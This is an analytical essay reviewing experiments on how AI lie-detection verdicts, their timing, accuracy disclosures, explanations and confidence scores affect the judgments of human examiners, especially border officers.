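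Overconfidence is better documented than its effect on decisions. In the game-show experiment, half of the participants placed themselves in the second-best quarter of performers, another 12% in the best quarter, and fewer than 4% in the bottom quarter. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people who overrate themselves may see a very confident machine as overconfident, which would explain why participants moved further from extreme scores. But the correlation with self-ratings is modest, and participants could have produced the same pattern by discounting the AI's scores uniformly.

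Professionals may have a further reason to resist. The experiment that affirmed the self-worth of polygraph examiners and border guards suggests that a verdict contradicting their own judgment threatens their self-worth. But an examiner whose job is to be suspicious may have little truth bias to overcome, and an agency that punishes missed liars makes it socially safer to accuse someone than to clear them. An officer could therefore follow a verdict that a student would resist, even if both trusted the software equally.

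### Telling the reasons apart

All of the mechanisms above can lead an examiner to follow a verdict she says she distrusts, but only some require her to change her mind about the person. An experiment could distinguish the two kinds by recording, after each verdict, both the decision she signs and her private estimate of the chance that the person is lying. Her supervisors would never see the estimate, and she would earn money if it proved accurate.

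| Reason for following a "lie" verdict | Private estimate | Change that should reduce deference |
|---|---|---|
| She doubts her own judgment more | Moves towards "lie" | Evidence that her own judgment is good |
| She doesn't look at other evidence | Moves towards "lie", and she opens few records | More time, or records placed in front of her |
| The verdict colours what she sees | Moves towards "lie", and she rates the behaviour as more suspicious | Rating the behaviour before the verdict appears |
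| She fears blame for overruling | Need not move beyond what the verdict warrants | Equal consequences for both kinds of error |
| The form allows only "lie" or "truth" | Moves a little, across her line for accusing | A form that accepts a percentage |

Comparing examiners who privately give the same estimate that someone is lying can help show why they follow a verdict they doubt. Suppose that, without a verdict, they sign "lie" once their estimate passes 50%. If they are worried about blame, that threshold should fall after a "lie" verdict and rise after a "truth" verdict. If they prefer to act, it should fall after a "lie" verdict but not rise after a "truth" verdict. If the verdict makes them doubt themselves, think they are missing evidence or reinterpret the behaviour, the threshold should stay at 50% while more of their estimates pass it.

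To tell those last three reasons apart, researchers would have to change one condition at a time. They could give a random half of the examiners honest feedback on their past accuracy, and log who opens the travel records when time is short. If the feedback changed how often examiners followed the verdict, that would suggest self-doubt. If time pressure increased deference only among examiners who didn't open the records, lack of checking would be the more likely reason.

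Asking for a private estimate could change the decision, because an examiner who has just put the chance of a lie at 30% may feel foolish signing "lie". Some participants should therefore sign a verdict without giving an estimate, so that researchers can check whether the question reduces deference. The experiment would also need real consequences for overruling the AI, at least to the examiner's standing with her supervisor, because an anonymous participant paid a few pence for a correct answer faces no blame for overruling it.

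## Should examiners judge before they see the verdict?

An agency can change when a verdict appears without changing the software or anyone's opinion of it. The officer's tablet could display "lie" before she asks any questions, or hide the verdict until she has recorded her own judgment, a procedure called judging first.

An examiner who judges before seeing the software's verdict can't be influenced by it when she interprets a pause or a vague answer. The agency also gets a record of her independent judgment, which the online experiments with written statements lacked. But once she has committed to a judgment, she may refuse to change it even when the software's verdict is right.

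### The same flag, before or after the clip

The most direct test in lie detection is the game-show experiment by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy. The contestants played for more than £13,000 on average, and 46% of them chose to steal it. The researchers trained an algorithm on the prize size and the faces, words, voices and ages of 302 contestants. It was right 65.6% of the time when tested on 128 others. It flagged only the contestants it rated more than 70% likely to steal or more than 70% likely to split.

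In the timing experiment, 597 participants watched the same 20 clips and estimated the chance that each contestant would steal. About a third saw no flags, a third saw flags before the clip, and a third afterwards. Each participant shown flags saw two "very likely to steal" flags and two "very likely to split" flags, and three of the four were right. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the algorithm was.

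| | No flags | Flag before the clip | Flag after the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of stealing, "steal" clips | 43.7% | 64.7% | 52.5% |
| Estimated chance of stealing, "split" clips | 37.4% | 26.7% | 36.3% |
| Correct guesses, "steal" clips | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |
| Correct guesses, "split" clips | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| Correct guesses, other clips | 55.0% | 58.1% | 55.6% |

Without flags, participants' estimates for the "steal" and "split" clips differed by 6 points. Late flags widened the gap to 16 points and early flags to 38. Early "steal" flags clearly improved accuracy, but the gains from late flags could be due to chance. The participants who saw early flags were also about three points more accurate on the other clips, even before their first flag, so this group probably happened to be slightly better at the task from the start.

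Both groups trusted the flags about equally, but participants noticed some of the difference in their behaviour. When asked to explain their guesses, 71% of those who saw early flags described following the algorithm or combining it with their own view, compared with 35% of those who saw late flags. People who saw late flags also rated their own accuracy about three points higher. That fits the idea that people rely less on a machine when they are more confident in themselves, but the gap seems too small to explain such a large effect.

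Participants who saw late flags had watched the clip and thought about their guess, but they had not recorded one, so this was not quite a test of judging first. An examiner who has already entered "truth" on a form might be even less likely to change that judgment.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also reviewed 13 earlier studies, mostly from medicine and other fields. Advice influenced people in all nine studies that gave it early and had little effect in the four that gave it late. Those studies differed in many other ways, so timing may not be the reason. In a counterexample from lie detection, people who had read a statement and then paid for a verdict nearly always followed it.

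### How much weight did the flags deserve?

Participants who saw early flags adjusted their estimates in both directions by more than their own opinion of the algorithm justified, which suggests a bias rather than just a stronger influence. They thought that 59.5% of "steal" flags were right, but gave those contestants a 64.7% chance of stealing. They thought that 61.9% of "split" flags were right, which implies about a 38% chance of stealing, but their average estimate was 26.7%. The clips themselves gave slight evidence in the same direction as the flags, which may explain a little of this.

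However, participants underrated the algorithm. In the researchers' tests, 64.3% of the contestants it rated very likely to steal actually stole, as did 20.7% of those it rated very likely to split. People who saw early flags gave estimates close to these figures, while people who saw late flags gave the algorithm too little weight. On average, then, people who saw early flags relied on the algorithm more than they could have defended, but no more than its accuracy justified, so this was not automation bias as usually defined.

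Averages can hide harm from individual flags. The direct test of automation bias is how people respond when the flag is wrong, but Serra-Garcia and Gneezy do not report responses to right and wrong flags separately. Their data files are available with the paper, so someone else could calculate them.

The published totals are consistent with people following right and wrong flags alike, though participants could have reached the same totals by following more of the right flags and fewer of the wrong ones. On the clips that were flagged for others, participants who saw no flags were right about 52% of the time. If half of them had adopted every flag, 75% of which were right, the group's overall accuracy would have risen to about 63%. Actual accuracy was 64% with early flags and 55% with late flags. The late-flag figure is what would happen if about one person in eight had adopted every flag.

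### A good machine and a bad machine

These rough rates of adoption show what an agency gains and loses by delaying the verdict. Suppose an examiner is right 54% of the time on her own. She adopts the machine's verdict in half of all cases if she sees it first, and in one case out of eight if she sees it last. She is no better at spotting wrong verdicts than right ones. Her accuracy is then:

accuracy = a + s × (m − a)

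Here a is her accuracy alone, m is the machine's accuracy, and s is the share of cases in which she adopts its verdict.

| | Verdict first | Verdict last | No machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right 75% of the time | 64.5% | 56.6% | 54% |
| Machine right 45% of the time | 49.5% | 52.9% | 54% |

Over 1,000 cases, delaying the verdict leads to about 79 fewer correct decisions with the good machine and about 34 more with the bad one. The examiner follows bad advice less often only because the delay makes her ignore advice in general.

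The bad machine is plausible, because the commercial language model that Miller and colleagues tried on soldiers was right less than half of the time. An agency that has not tested its software on its own cases may not know which kind of machine it has. In this example, the agency should expect more correct decisions from showing the verdict first if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the machine is the good one, and from delaying the verdict if it thinks the chance is lower.

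That break-even point assumes that all mistakes are equally bad and that half of the people examined are lying. At a border, where few travellers lie, the agency has to decide how many honest people it is willing to stop for each liar it catches, whether examiners judge before or after they see the verdict.

The case for judging first would be much stronger if doing so made people better at telling wrong verdicts from right ones. They would then follow far fewer wrong verdicts than before and almost as many right ones.

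### Writing down an answer first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs, with help from an AI. Some saw the AI's answers together with the image. The others entered a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's answers, and could then revise it.

As in the worked example, the radiologists who diagnosed first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed a provisional diagnosis. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its answers immediately gained only slightly in accuracy because they followed its mistakes too. For critical or life-threatening findings, diagnosing first made little difference.

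People may stick with a first judgment partly because changing their mind is unpleasant. Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which people felt more regret after reversing a decision, even when the reversal had improved the outcome. An examiner might find it easier to move from "40% likely to be lying" to "53%" than from "truth" to "lie", so an agency could ask for a percentage at the first step. None of these experiments compared the two formats.

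The radiologists who diagnosed first took no longer, but they found the AI less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's second opinion. The same reluctance in lie detection would waste useful disagreements. In the polygraph study by Cushman and Horvath, treating opposite answers from a human and an algorithm as inconclusive reduced errors. An agency that wants this benefit may have to send disagreements to a colleague automatically, because an examiner who has already committed to an answer may not ask for help.

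Judging before seeing the verdict is a cognitive forcing function, a technique that interrupts people so that they think before accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these techniques to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Buçinca and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known test with AI, an online experiment reported in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

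Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose an answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table pools those three forms of forcing and shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
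| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of right answers by 19 points, more than tripling it, although people without any AI still did far better on those meals. The share who followed a wrong suggestion fell from 64% to 48%. But overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The AI was right on three quarters of the meals, which implies that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%.

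Unlike the radiologists, these participants seem to have become somewhat more selective, since they gained much more on wrong suggestions than they lost on right ones. But judging first may not be the cause. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forms of forcing, though they may have had too few participants to detect any. Participants could also check the AI against a picture of the food, whereas an examiner looking at a nervous traveller has nothing so informative to check.

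Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 participants predicted whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing techniques failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly on participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Predicting violence resembles lie detection more than choosing ingredients does, because both involve judging a person from ambiguous signs. Fogliato and colleagues mention two earlier experiments in which people recorded a prediction before seeing the AI's. One found marginal gains in accuracy and the other found no difference.

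### When the examiner's observations go into the machine

An agency could ask the examiner to record her observations instead of a judgment. Jensen and colleagues tested a version of this in 2009 with 167 students who watched ten interviews about cheating. One decision aid analysed the interviewee's words. With another, users rated their impressions of the interviewee, such as how plausible, anxious and cooperative he seemed, and the aid calculated a recommendation from the ratings. A third combined both kinds of information.

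| Information the aid used | Aid correct | Users correct |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | 51.7% |
| Interviewee's words | 60.0% | 55.1% |
| User's ratings | 48.1% | 47.7% |
| Words and ratings | 62.4% | 55.2% |

Users accepted more recommendations from the aids that asked for their ratings, but entering the ratings did not make users more accurate. The combined aid was slightly better than the one that analysed only words, and its users accepted its advice more often, but they were no more accurate. Jensen and colleagues call this combination "potentially dangerous". They had expected acceptance to rise because people who supply the information may understand the recommendation better and feel that it is partly their own.

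Some of the agreement may have a less worrying explanation. In pilot tests, participants decided whether someone was lying and then adjusted their ratings to match. If an examiner already thinks an applicant is lying, she may rate him as implausible and anxious. The aid then calculates "lie" from her ratings, and she agrees with it. This would look like deference to the aid, even though its verdict only reflected her own opinion. The experiment could not distinguish this from actual deference because nobody recorded participants' judgments before they gave their ratings.

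Even an examiner who doesn't defer to the software may count her own impressions twice if they feed into its verdict. Jensen, Lowry and Jenkins (2011), in *Effects of Automated and Participative Decision Support in Computer-Aided Credibility Assessment*, also found that asking for users' impressions raised acceptance without raising accuracy. This seems to be a fuller account of the same experiment, so it adds little independent support. An agency that wants examiners to record their observations should probably keep those observations out of the software's calculation, so that agreement between examiner and software still counts as evidence.

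### A label beside two faces

Border officers also compare travellers' faces with passport photographs, and experiments on that task show more precisely how a machine's answer affects a person's judgement. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate pairs of faces on a seven-step scale, from certainly different people to certainly the same person. Some saw a label, "same person" or "different people", beside each pair. The researchers told one group that the labels came from a computer and another that they came from a human.

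Of the volunteers who saw labels, half saw each pair labeled "same" and half saw it labeled "different." The labels were therefore right only half of the time, which made them uninformative. The volunteers did not know that, and the labels shifted their ratings by a full step. Here too, reliance did not follow trust, as volunteers trusted humans less than computers to identify people but were influenced as much by labels attributed to a human as by those attributed to a computer.

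The labels changed how much evidence volunteers needed before judging two faces to be the same or different (their criterion, in signal detection terms), but not how well they could tell matching faces from different ones (their sensitivity). A "lie" verdict might affect an examiner in the same way. It is sensible to lower the criterion after a reliable warning, but the volunteers were wrong to do so for labels that carried no information.

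Howard and colleagues always showed the label and the faces together, so they did not test the order of judgment. Their result suggests that judging first would keep the label from shifting the first rating, but would not make people better at matching faces. Telling people to disregard the label may not be enough. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which participants followed the labels even after being told to ignore them.

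That paper found that people rely more on the algorithm when they are short of time, which suggests a weakness in judging first, because a rushed officer could enter any answer just to reveal the verdict. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that labels had more influence when masks made the faces harder to compare. Lies are even harder to judge, which might make examiners more dependent on the machine. But the participants who largely ignored a classifier's scores on written statements show that people don't always defer to a machine when a task is hard.

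### Evidence first, verdict last

Forensic scientists have gone furthest in making rules about the order of judgment. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. *Biased and Biasing*, an article on bias in forensic work, reports that an official review found that circular reasoning contributed to the error, and that the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly in response. In this approach, called linear sequential unmasking, an examiner studies the mark from the crime scene before she sees the suspect's print. Otherwise she may find features in a blurred mark because she has just seen them in the print.

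An expanded version of the procedure covers other kinds of evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant to their task. A handwriting expert, for example, reads the disputed document before she sees the suspect's writing. This argument is based on how bias arises and does not show how many mistakes the procedure prevents. The polygraph experiments with false confessions support the reasoning.

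Applying the rule to polygraph tests would be simple and have little downside. An agency could move the algorithm's result from the first page of the file, where the Texas examiners found it, to the end, and have the examiner score the charts before reading it. The charts would not change in the meantime, and the examiner would lose only the chance to use the result to guide where she looks.

Hiding the verdict is harder in a border interview, because an officer who sees it only at the end cannot ask about the answer the software flagged. She could instead check the traveller's documents, ask her standard questions and record how likely she thinks it is that he is lying. The tablet would then show the verdict, and she could ask more questions or telephone his hotel before making a final decision. Nobody has tested this sequence with border officers, but it would let the officer use the verdict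 to look for new evidence while keeping a record of her first judgment.

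## Does it help to show accuracy, confidence or reasons?

Along with the verdict, the tablet could show an officer how often the system is right, its confidence score for this traveller, or which of his answers led to the verdict. Any of these might help her decide whether to follow the verdict. They might also just make her more likely to agree with it, which is useful if the system is accurate and harmful if it isn't.

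Researchers can separate these two effects only by including enough cases where the AI is wrong. Some of the best-known experiments used a machine that was right almost nine times out of ten. With such a machine, anything that makes people agree with it more often will look like an improvement.

### Telling people how good the AI is

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya and colleagues tested disclosure with AIs whose accuracy ranged from worse than guessing to fairly good. They used material from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only the real one had to answer questions truthfully.

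Each of the 545 participants read transcripts of five episodes and picked the contestant they believed in each one. They then saw the AI's pick for each episode and could keep their own or switch. They earned $3 if their final pick was correct in one randomly chosen episode.

The AI's picks came from GPT-4, which was right on 56% of 132 episodes. The researchers chose sets of five episodes in which it had been right on one, two or three, so its accuracy was 20%, 40% or 60%. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. About half of the participants learned the AI's accuracy before deciding whether to switch.

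| AI's accuracy | Accuracy disclosed | Switched to the AI's pick | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 21.5% | 30.1% | 25.5% |
| 20% | Yes | 13.6% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| 40% | No | 24.3% | 39.8% | 37.5% |
| 40% | Yes | 17.1% | 41.8% | 44.0% |
| 60% | No | 24.9% | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| 60% | Yes | 22.9% | 36.2% | 46.2% |

Participants who weren't told how accurate the three AIs were switched to each one's verdicts about equally often. The least accurate AI lowered their accuracy by 4.6 percentage points compared with judging alone. Participants who were told how inaccurate it was switched to its verdicts about a third less often, and their accuracy hardly changed.

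The evidence that disclosure reduced switching is solid, but the benefit to accuracy is less certain, because both groups ended up at about 25%. Right answers fell from 137 out of 455 to 116 in the group without disclosure, and from 116 to 114 in the group with it. The initial gap, which left the disclosure group with fewer right answers to lose, was probably chance, because the groups had not yet received different information when they made their first picks.

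Disclosing the AI's accuracy also left considerable over-reliance. When an AI picks the honest contestant only 20% of the time, the two contestants it doesn't pick each have a 40% chance on average of being the honest one. Participants who disagreed with it should therefore normally have kept their own pick. If they disagreed with it on two thirds of episodes, as they would by picking at random, those who knew its accuracy still gave way in about a fifth of their disagreements.

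With the best AI, participants made the opposite error and switched too rarely. The AI's pick had a 60% chance of being right, against 20% for each of the other options, so a participant with no strong evidence should have switched at every disagreement. On the same assumption, participants switched in only a little over a third of disagreements, and disclosure didn't raise that share. They were right 46–48% of the time, but would have been right 60% of the time if they had copied every pick.

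Participants' expectations help to explain both results. Those who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy thought afterwards that it had been right on about 2.8 of the five episodes, whichever AI they had seen. Another group, asked before seeing any picks and paid for correct answers, expected about 3.2. People therefore started out expecting roughly 60% accuracy, which was three times the worst AI's actual accuracy and matched the best AI's. Among participants who weren't told the AI's accuracy, the chance of switching was about four percentage points higher for each additional correct pick they expected from the AI.

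They also overrated themselves. On average, they thought their own pick had about a 62% chance of being right, but the true figure was 35%. Learning that the AI was right 20% of the time corrected a large overestimate of its accuracy. A figure of 60% was close to what they had already assumed, and gave them no reason to prefer the AI's pick to their own. An agency that tells examiners only how accurate the software is will correct their view of the software but not their overconfidence in their own judgment.

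Participants in this experiment had unusually good information because they knew how many of the five picks in front of them were right. An agency can only quote results from earlier tests on other people.

### "50%" and "5 out of 10"

A percentage alone may have a different effect. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used a much-studied set of Chicago hotel reviews, half of them fake. Their classifier, which gives each word a weight, was right on about 87% of the 320 reviews they kept for testing. Each group of 80 participants judged these reviews, 20 per person, and earned a bonus for correct answers.

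| Shown with the review | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Verdict | 61.9% |
| Verdict and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Verdict and a statement that the machine is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Machine alone | 87.0% |

The accuracy statement added almost 13 points compared with the bare verdict. Participants who saw it also finished fastest, averaging 8.3 minutes compared with about 11 across the whole experiment. They may have read the reviews less carefully once they had a good reason to follow the machine, though the timing also includes the instructions and a questionnaire.

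Lai and Tan then gave other groups the same verdicts with false accuracy figures of 70%, 60% or 50%. Agreement with the machine fell only slightly as the figure fell. Participants who were told it was 50% accurate still agreed with it more than participants who were given no figure. If half the reviews are fake, a machine that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so the participants who were told 50% should have ignored it.

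When people were also told that the machine was correct 5 out of 10 times, agreement fell by about 10 points, to roughly the level of the group given no figure. But that group was also following the machine to some extent, so even people told that the machine was right only half the time, as often as a coin toss, did not disregard it.

In the game-show experiment, a low figure reduced reliance, but here it increased reliance. The wording may partly explain the difference, because Bhattacharya and colleagues gave a count, "one of the five sets", along with the percentage. A figure of 20% also sounds like failure, while 50% may not, and the game-show participants had already committed to a pick. The two experiments differ in too many ways to settle which of these mattered, but a count is easy to add, and nothing in either experiment suggests that it does harm.

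An examiner should see a count for verdicts like the one she is looking at, such as "of every 100 people flagged at this crossing, about two were lying." Unlike a single accuracy figure, this count would also reflect how rare lies are.

### Highlighted words, including random ones

Reasons seem more useful than a percentage, because an examiner can inspect them and may notice when they are bad. Lai and Tan highlighted the ten words in each review that most influenced the machine's decision, shading the more important ones darker. The highlighting alone helped participants only slightly, but when the machine's verdict was also shown, their accuracy rose to 72.5% and they agreed with 78.7% of verdicts.

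These two figures reveal how selective participants were. Let r be the share of right verdicts they followed, and w the share of wrong ones. The machine was right 87% of the time, so:

0.87r + 0.13w = 0.787 (agreement)

0.87r + 0.13(1 − w) = 0.725 (accuracy)

Solving these gives about 79% for r and 74% for w, so participants followed wrong verdicts almost as often as right ones. They did well because the machine was rarely wrong. If they had followed a machine that was right half the time at the same rates, they would have been correct on about 53% of reviews.

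Another group saw the verdict with ten words highlighted at random. Their agreement was 73.4%, significantly higher than with the verdict alone. The real highlights raised agreement further, so participants responded partly to which words were highlighted and partly to the mere presence of highlighting.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses these data by separating the loss from relying on the machine too much or too little overall from the loss from relying on it in the wrong cases. The highlights and the 87% statement led to similar overall reliance, but participants who saw the statement were better at judging when the machine would do better than a person. The proposed explanation is that an accuracy figure, unlike highlights, gives people information about how verdicts relate to the truth. It is unclear how this would work, because the figure was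 the same for every review and could not point to any particular mistake.

### Why is "Chicago" suspicious?

"Chicago" was one of the words that marked a review as fake. People who invent a hotel stay tend to name the city, while real guests are more likely to mention specific places. The highlighting accurately shows how the machine reached its verdict, but a participant who sees "Chicago" shaded dark has no way of knowing why the word suggests a fake, so she can't use the highlight to judge whether the verdict is right.

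*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) tested tutorials that taught people a model's patterns for spotting fake reviews before they judged any themselves. Some participants read guidelines from research on fake reviews, for instance that genuine ones describe rooms and locations more concretely. Others worked through ten examples and, after each, saw the correct answer and the words that pointed to it. When participants judged 20 reviews without help, they were right about 60% of the time. They did better with each of the five kinds of tutorial than with none, but for three kinds the difference could be due to chance. Participants rated the tutorials more highly than the results warranted, and 90% of those who received both guidelines and selected examples called them useful.

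In a second experiment, all participants took that combined tutorial and then received different amounts of help. Highlights in a single colour made no clear difference. Highlights in two colours, red for words typical of fake reviews and green for words typical of genuine ones, raised accuracy to about 70%. Adding the verdict, the guidelines and a statement that the machine was 86% accurate did not improve accuracy significantly further.

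Lai and colleagues see this highlighting as a way to help people without telling them the machine's verdict, but using two colours nearly reveals it. In one of their examples, seven of the ten highlighted words are red and three are green, so a participant can work out the verdict by counting. Lai and Tan had used a single colour in the earlier experiment to avoid revealing the verdict.

Some participants may have improved on the machine's judgment. Of the 320 who had at least the two-colour highlights, 26 were more accurate than the machine on their 20 reviews, compared with two of the 480 in the tutorial experiment. Luck probably accounts for some of the 26, since so many people judged only 20 reviews each.

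People did better with highlights explaining the verdicts of a simple word-weighting classifier than with highlights explaining those of the language model BERT, even though BERT was right on 90.9% of the test reviews and the simple classifier on 86.3%. This could be a problem for lie detectors that combine dozens of facial or vocal measurements, since an officer may not be able to make sense of any short list of them.

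Before the main experiments, Lai and colleagues interviewed 16 engineering students as they worked. All 12 who saw examples were confused about why particular words counted as deceptive, and several memorised the words. Someone would have to understand why "Chicago" was a clue, not just memorise it, to anticipate that it would stop working for hotels in another city.

### Counting two kinds of success

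In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) ask people for a judgment before and after they see the AI's advice. They look only at cases where the first judgment and the advice differ, because agreement alone doesn't show that the advice changed anyone's mind.

This yields two measures, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out for an experiment on fake reviews. Relative AI reliance is the share of her mistakes that she corrects when the AI offers the right answer:

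relative AI reliance = (first wrong, AI right, finally right) / (first wrong, AI right)

Relative self-reliance is the share of her correct judgments that she keeps when the AI contradicts them:

relative self-reliance = (first right, AI wrong, finally right) / (first right, AI wrong)

Each term in brackets is a number of cases. An examiner who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and one who never follows it scores the reverse. A good display would raise one score without lowering the other.

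Suppose an examiner judges 100 people before seeing the AI's verdicts and gets 55 right. The AI gets 70 right, of which she got 40 right and 30 wrong. It gets the other 30 wrong, of which she got 15 right and 15 wrong. She changes her mind only when the AI disagrees with her. The table compares two invented displays, one that shows only the verdict and one that adds persuasive reasons.

| | Verdict alone | Verdict with reasons |
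|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 12 of 30 (40%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 12 of 15 (80%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Correct final judgments | 40 + 12 + 12 = 64 | 40 + 21 + 6 = 67 |

Showing her the AI's reasons raises her accuracy by three points, but she now gives up most of her correct judgments when the AI contradicts them. An agency that looked only at the bottom row would miss this and choose to show the reasons.

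Suppose the agency then uses the same display with an AI that is right about only 45 people, 25 she also got right and 20 she got wrong. This AI contradicts her other 30 correct judgments. If her two reliance rates stay the same, she ends with 25 + 8 + 24 = 57 correct judgments when she sees only the verdict, and 25 + 14 + 12 = 51 when she also sees the reasons, which is fewer than the 55 she got right without any AI.

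Schemmer and colleagues point out that people can improve on an AI only if they can recognise some pattern in its mistakes. If its errors look the same as its correct answers, a person does best to follow it every time if it is more accurate than they are on average, and otherwise to ignore it. In lie detection, most errors may look like correct answers. A truthful traveller who happens to answer vaguely looks just like a liar who does, so an examiner can't tell them apart by learning that the AI flagged the answer as vague.

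The measures leave out every case in which the AI agrees with the examiner, so they miss the harm done when a verdict of "lie" strengthens a mistaken suspicion. They also require the examiner to judge first, which by itself makes people less willing to change their minds, so the results may not apply to a tablet that shows the verdict immediately.

Earlier experiments on explanations had mixed results. Schemmer and colleagues list five that showed people which features of a case had influenced the AI, much as highlighted words do. Two found that this helped people rely on the AI appropriately, two found that it made them worse at this, and one found no effect.

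### When the AI writes its own explanation

Current systems can write a paragraph defending a verdict, which is easier to follow than a set of shaded words, and also easier to believe. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check answers to questions such as where a study took place or what it found. An AI had supposedly extracted the answers from articles about threatened animals, but the researchers had made 30% of the answers wrong. One group checked them against the full article, another saw the three paragraphs most relevant to each answer, and a third read an explanation written by a language model.

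The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. People given the paragraphs judged the answers about as well as people given the full article, but people given the explanations accepted more answers and caught fewer errors. The researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. A model with more neutral instructions might mislead people less.

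The task was to check extracted data, and anyone could look up the correct answers in the article. An examiner rarely has a text that settles whether someone is lying, so she would have less evidence to check a fluent explanation against. But she would probably know more about travellers than these participants knew about threatened animals.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved people's reliance overall by two to four percentage points, but did not make them better at spotting bad advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Breaking the advice down by the type of data behind it, instead of giving a single piece of advice, also made people less likely to correct the AI's mistakes. This finding is relevant to designers who want to show an officer separate results for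 the face, the voice and the words, because those results may look like independent pieces of evidence.

What an explanation contains also matters. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or the explanation contradicted itself. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the AI's explanations tended to report relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on it less. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrusted the AI may have gone looking for the evidence.

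A lie detector could sometimes point to evidence that an officer can check. If it reports "He gave two different hotel names, at 2:10 and 6:45 in the recording", she can listen to both moments in a minute and will find out if the transcription was wrong. "His answers lacked the detail typical of honest travellers" gives her nothing specific to check. Both kinds of explanation help only if she reads them, and many of the law enforcement professionals who tested an earlier decision aid never opened its explanations.

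### A confidence score has to be true

A confidence score, unlike a bare verdict, could help an examiner give more weight to verdicts in clear cases than in close ones if the system is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In a calibrated system, 90% of the verdicts marked "90% sure" are correct.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 verdicts and is right on 700. It marks 500 of the verdicts "90% sure" and the other 500 "50% sure". An examiner who is right 54% of the time without help follows the "90% sure" verdicts and uses her own judgment for the rest.

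| | Follows every verdict | Follows only the "90% sure" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated scores | 70% correct | 72% correct |
| Scores unrelated to accuracy | 70% correct | 62% correct |

In the top row, she gets 450 correct answers from the confident verdicts and 270 from her own judgment. In the bottom row, the "90% sure" verdicts are right only 70% of the time, like all the others, so she gets 350 correct answers from them and still 270 from her own judgment. Her strategy is sensible, but with inaccurate scores it leaves her worse off than if she had never seen the scores.

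Even good scores raise her accuracy by only two percentage points, because they have her replace verdicts that are no better than chance with her own judgment, which is hardly better. The scores would help more if she used them to decide which cases to spend time on. If she checked documents in the 500 uncertain cases and got 70% of those right, her overall accuracy would be 80%.

The experiment by Loconte and colleagues, in which people moved further from confident accusations, can't show whether calibrated scores help, because the researchers assigned the AI's confidence at random. The accurate model was right 89% of the time whether it seemed hesitant or certain. Participants' discounting of extreme scores was therefore closer to the truth about this AI, though they had no way to know that. Its apparent hesitation was also uninformative, but participants didn't ignore it.

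Scores from real detectors have given some indication of how likely a verdict is to be right. Kleinberg and Verschuere's classifier was less accurate when its scores were near the middle. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's algorithm may have been a little overconfident. The contestants it rated more than 70% likely to steal did so slightly less often than that, but the test had so few contestants that the gap may be due to chance.

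Calibration also depends on how common lying is. If a system is calibrated on equal numbers of liars and honest people, a score of "90% likely to be lying" means the odds are 9 to 1 that a person from such a group is lying. If 1% of travellers lie, the odds before the verdict are 1 to 99, and the same evidence raises them to 9 to 99, a chance of about 8%. The tablet would still display 90% unless someone had recalibrated the system using border cases in which the agency knew who had lied.

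Attempts to communicate uncertainty in other fields have had modest results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images. A permanent warning about relying on the AI reduced over-reliance in some versions of the task, as did highlighting the AI's least certain words. Neither generally made people better at deciding when to rely on the AI, and some groups became more confident after relying on it badly. Explanations that changed with the AI's confidence had more success in one of the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues list.

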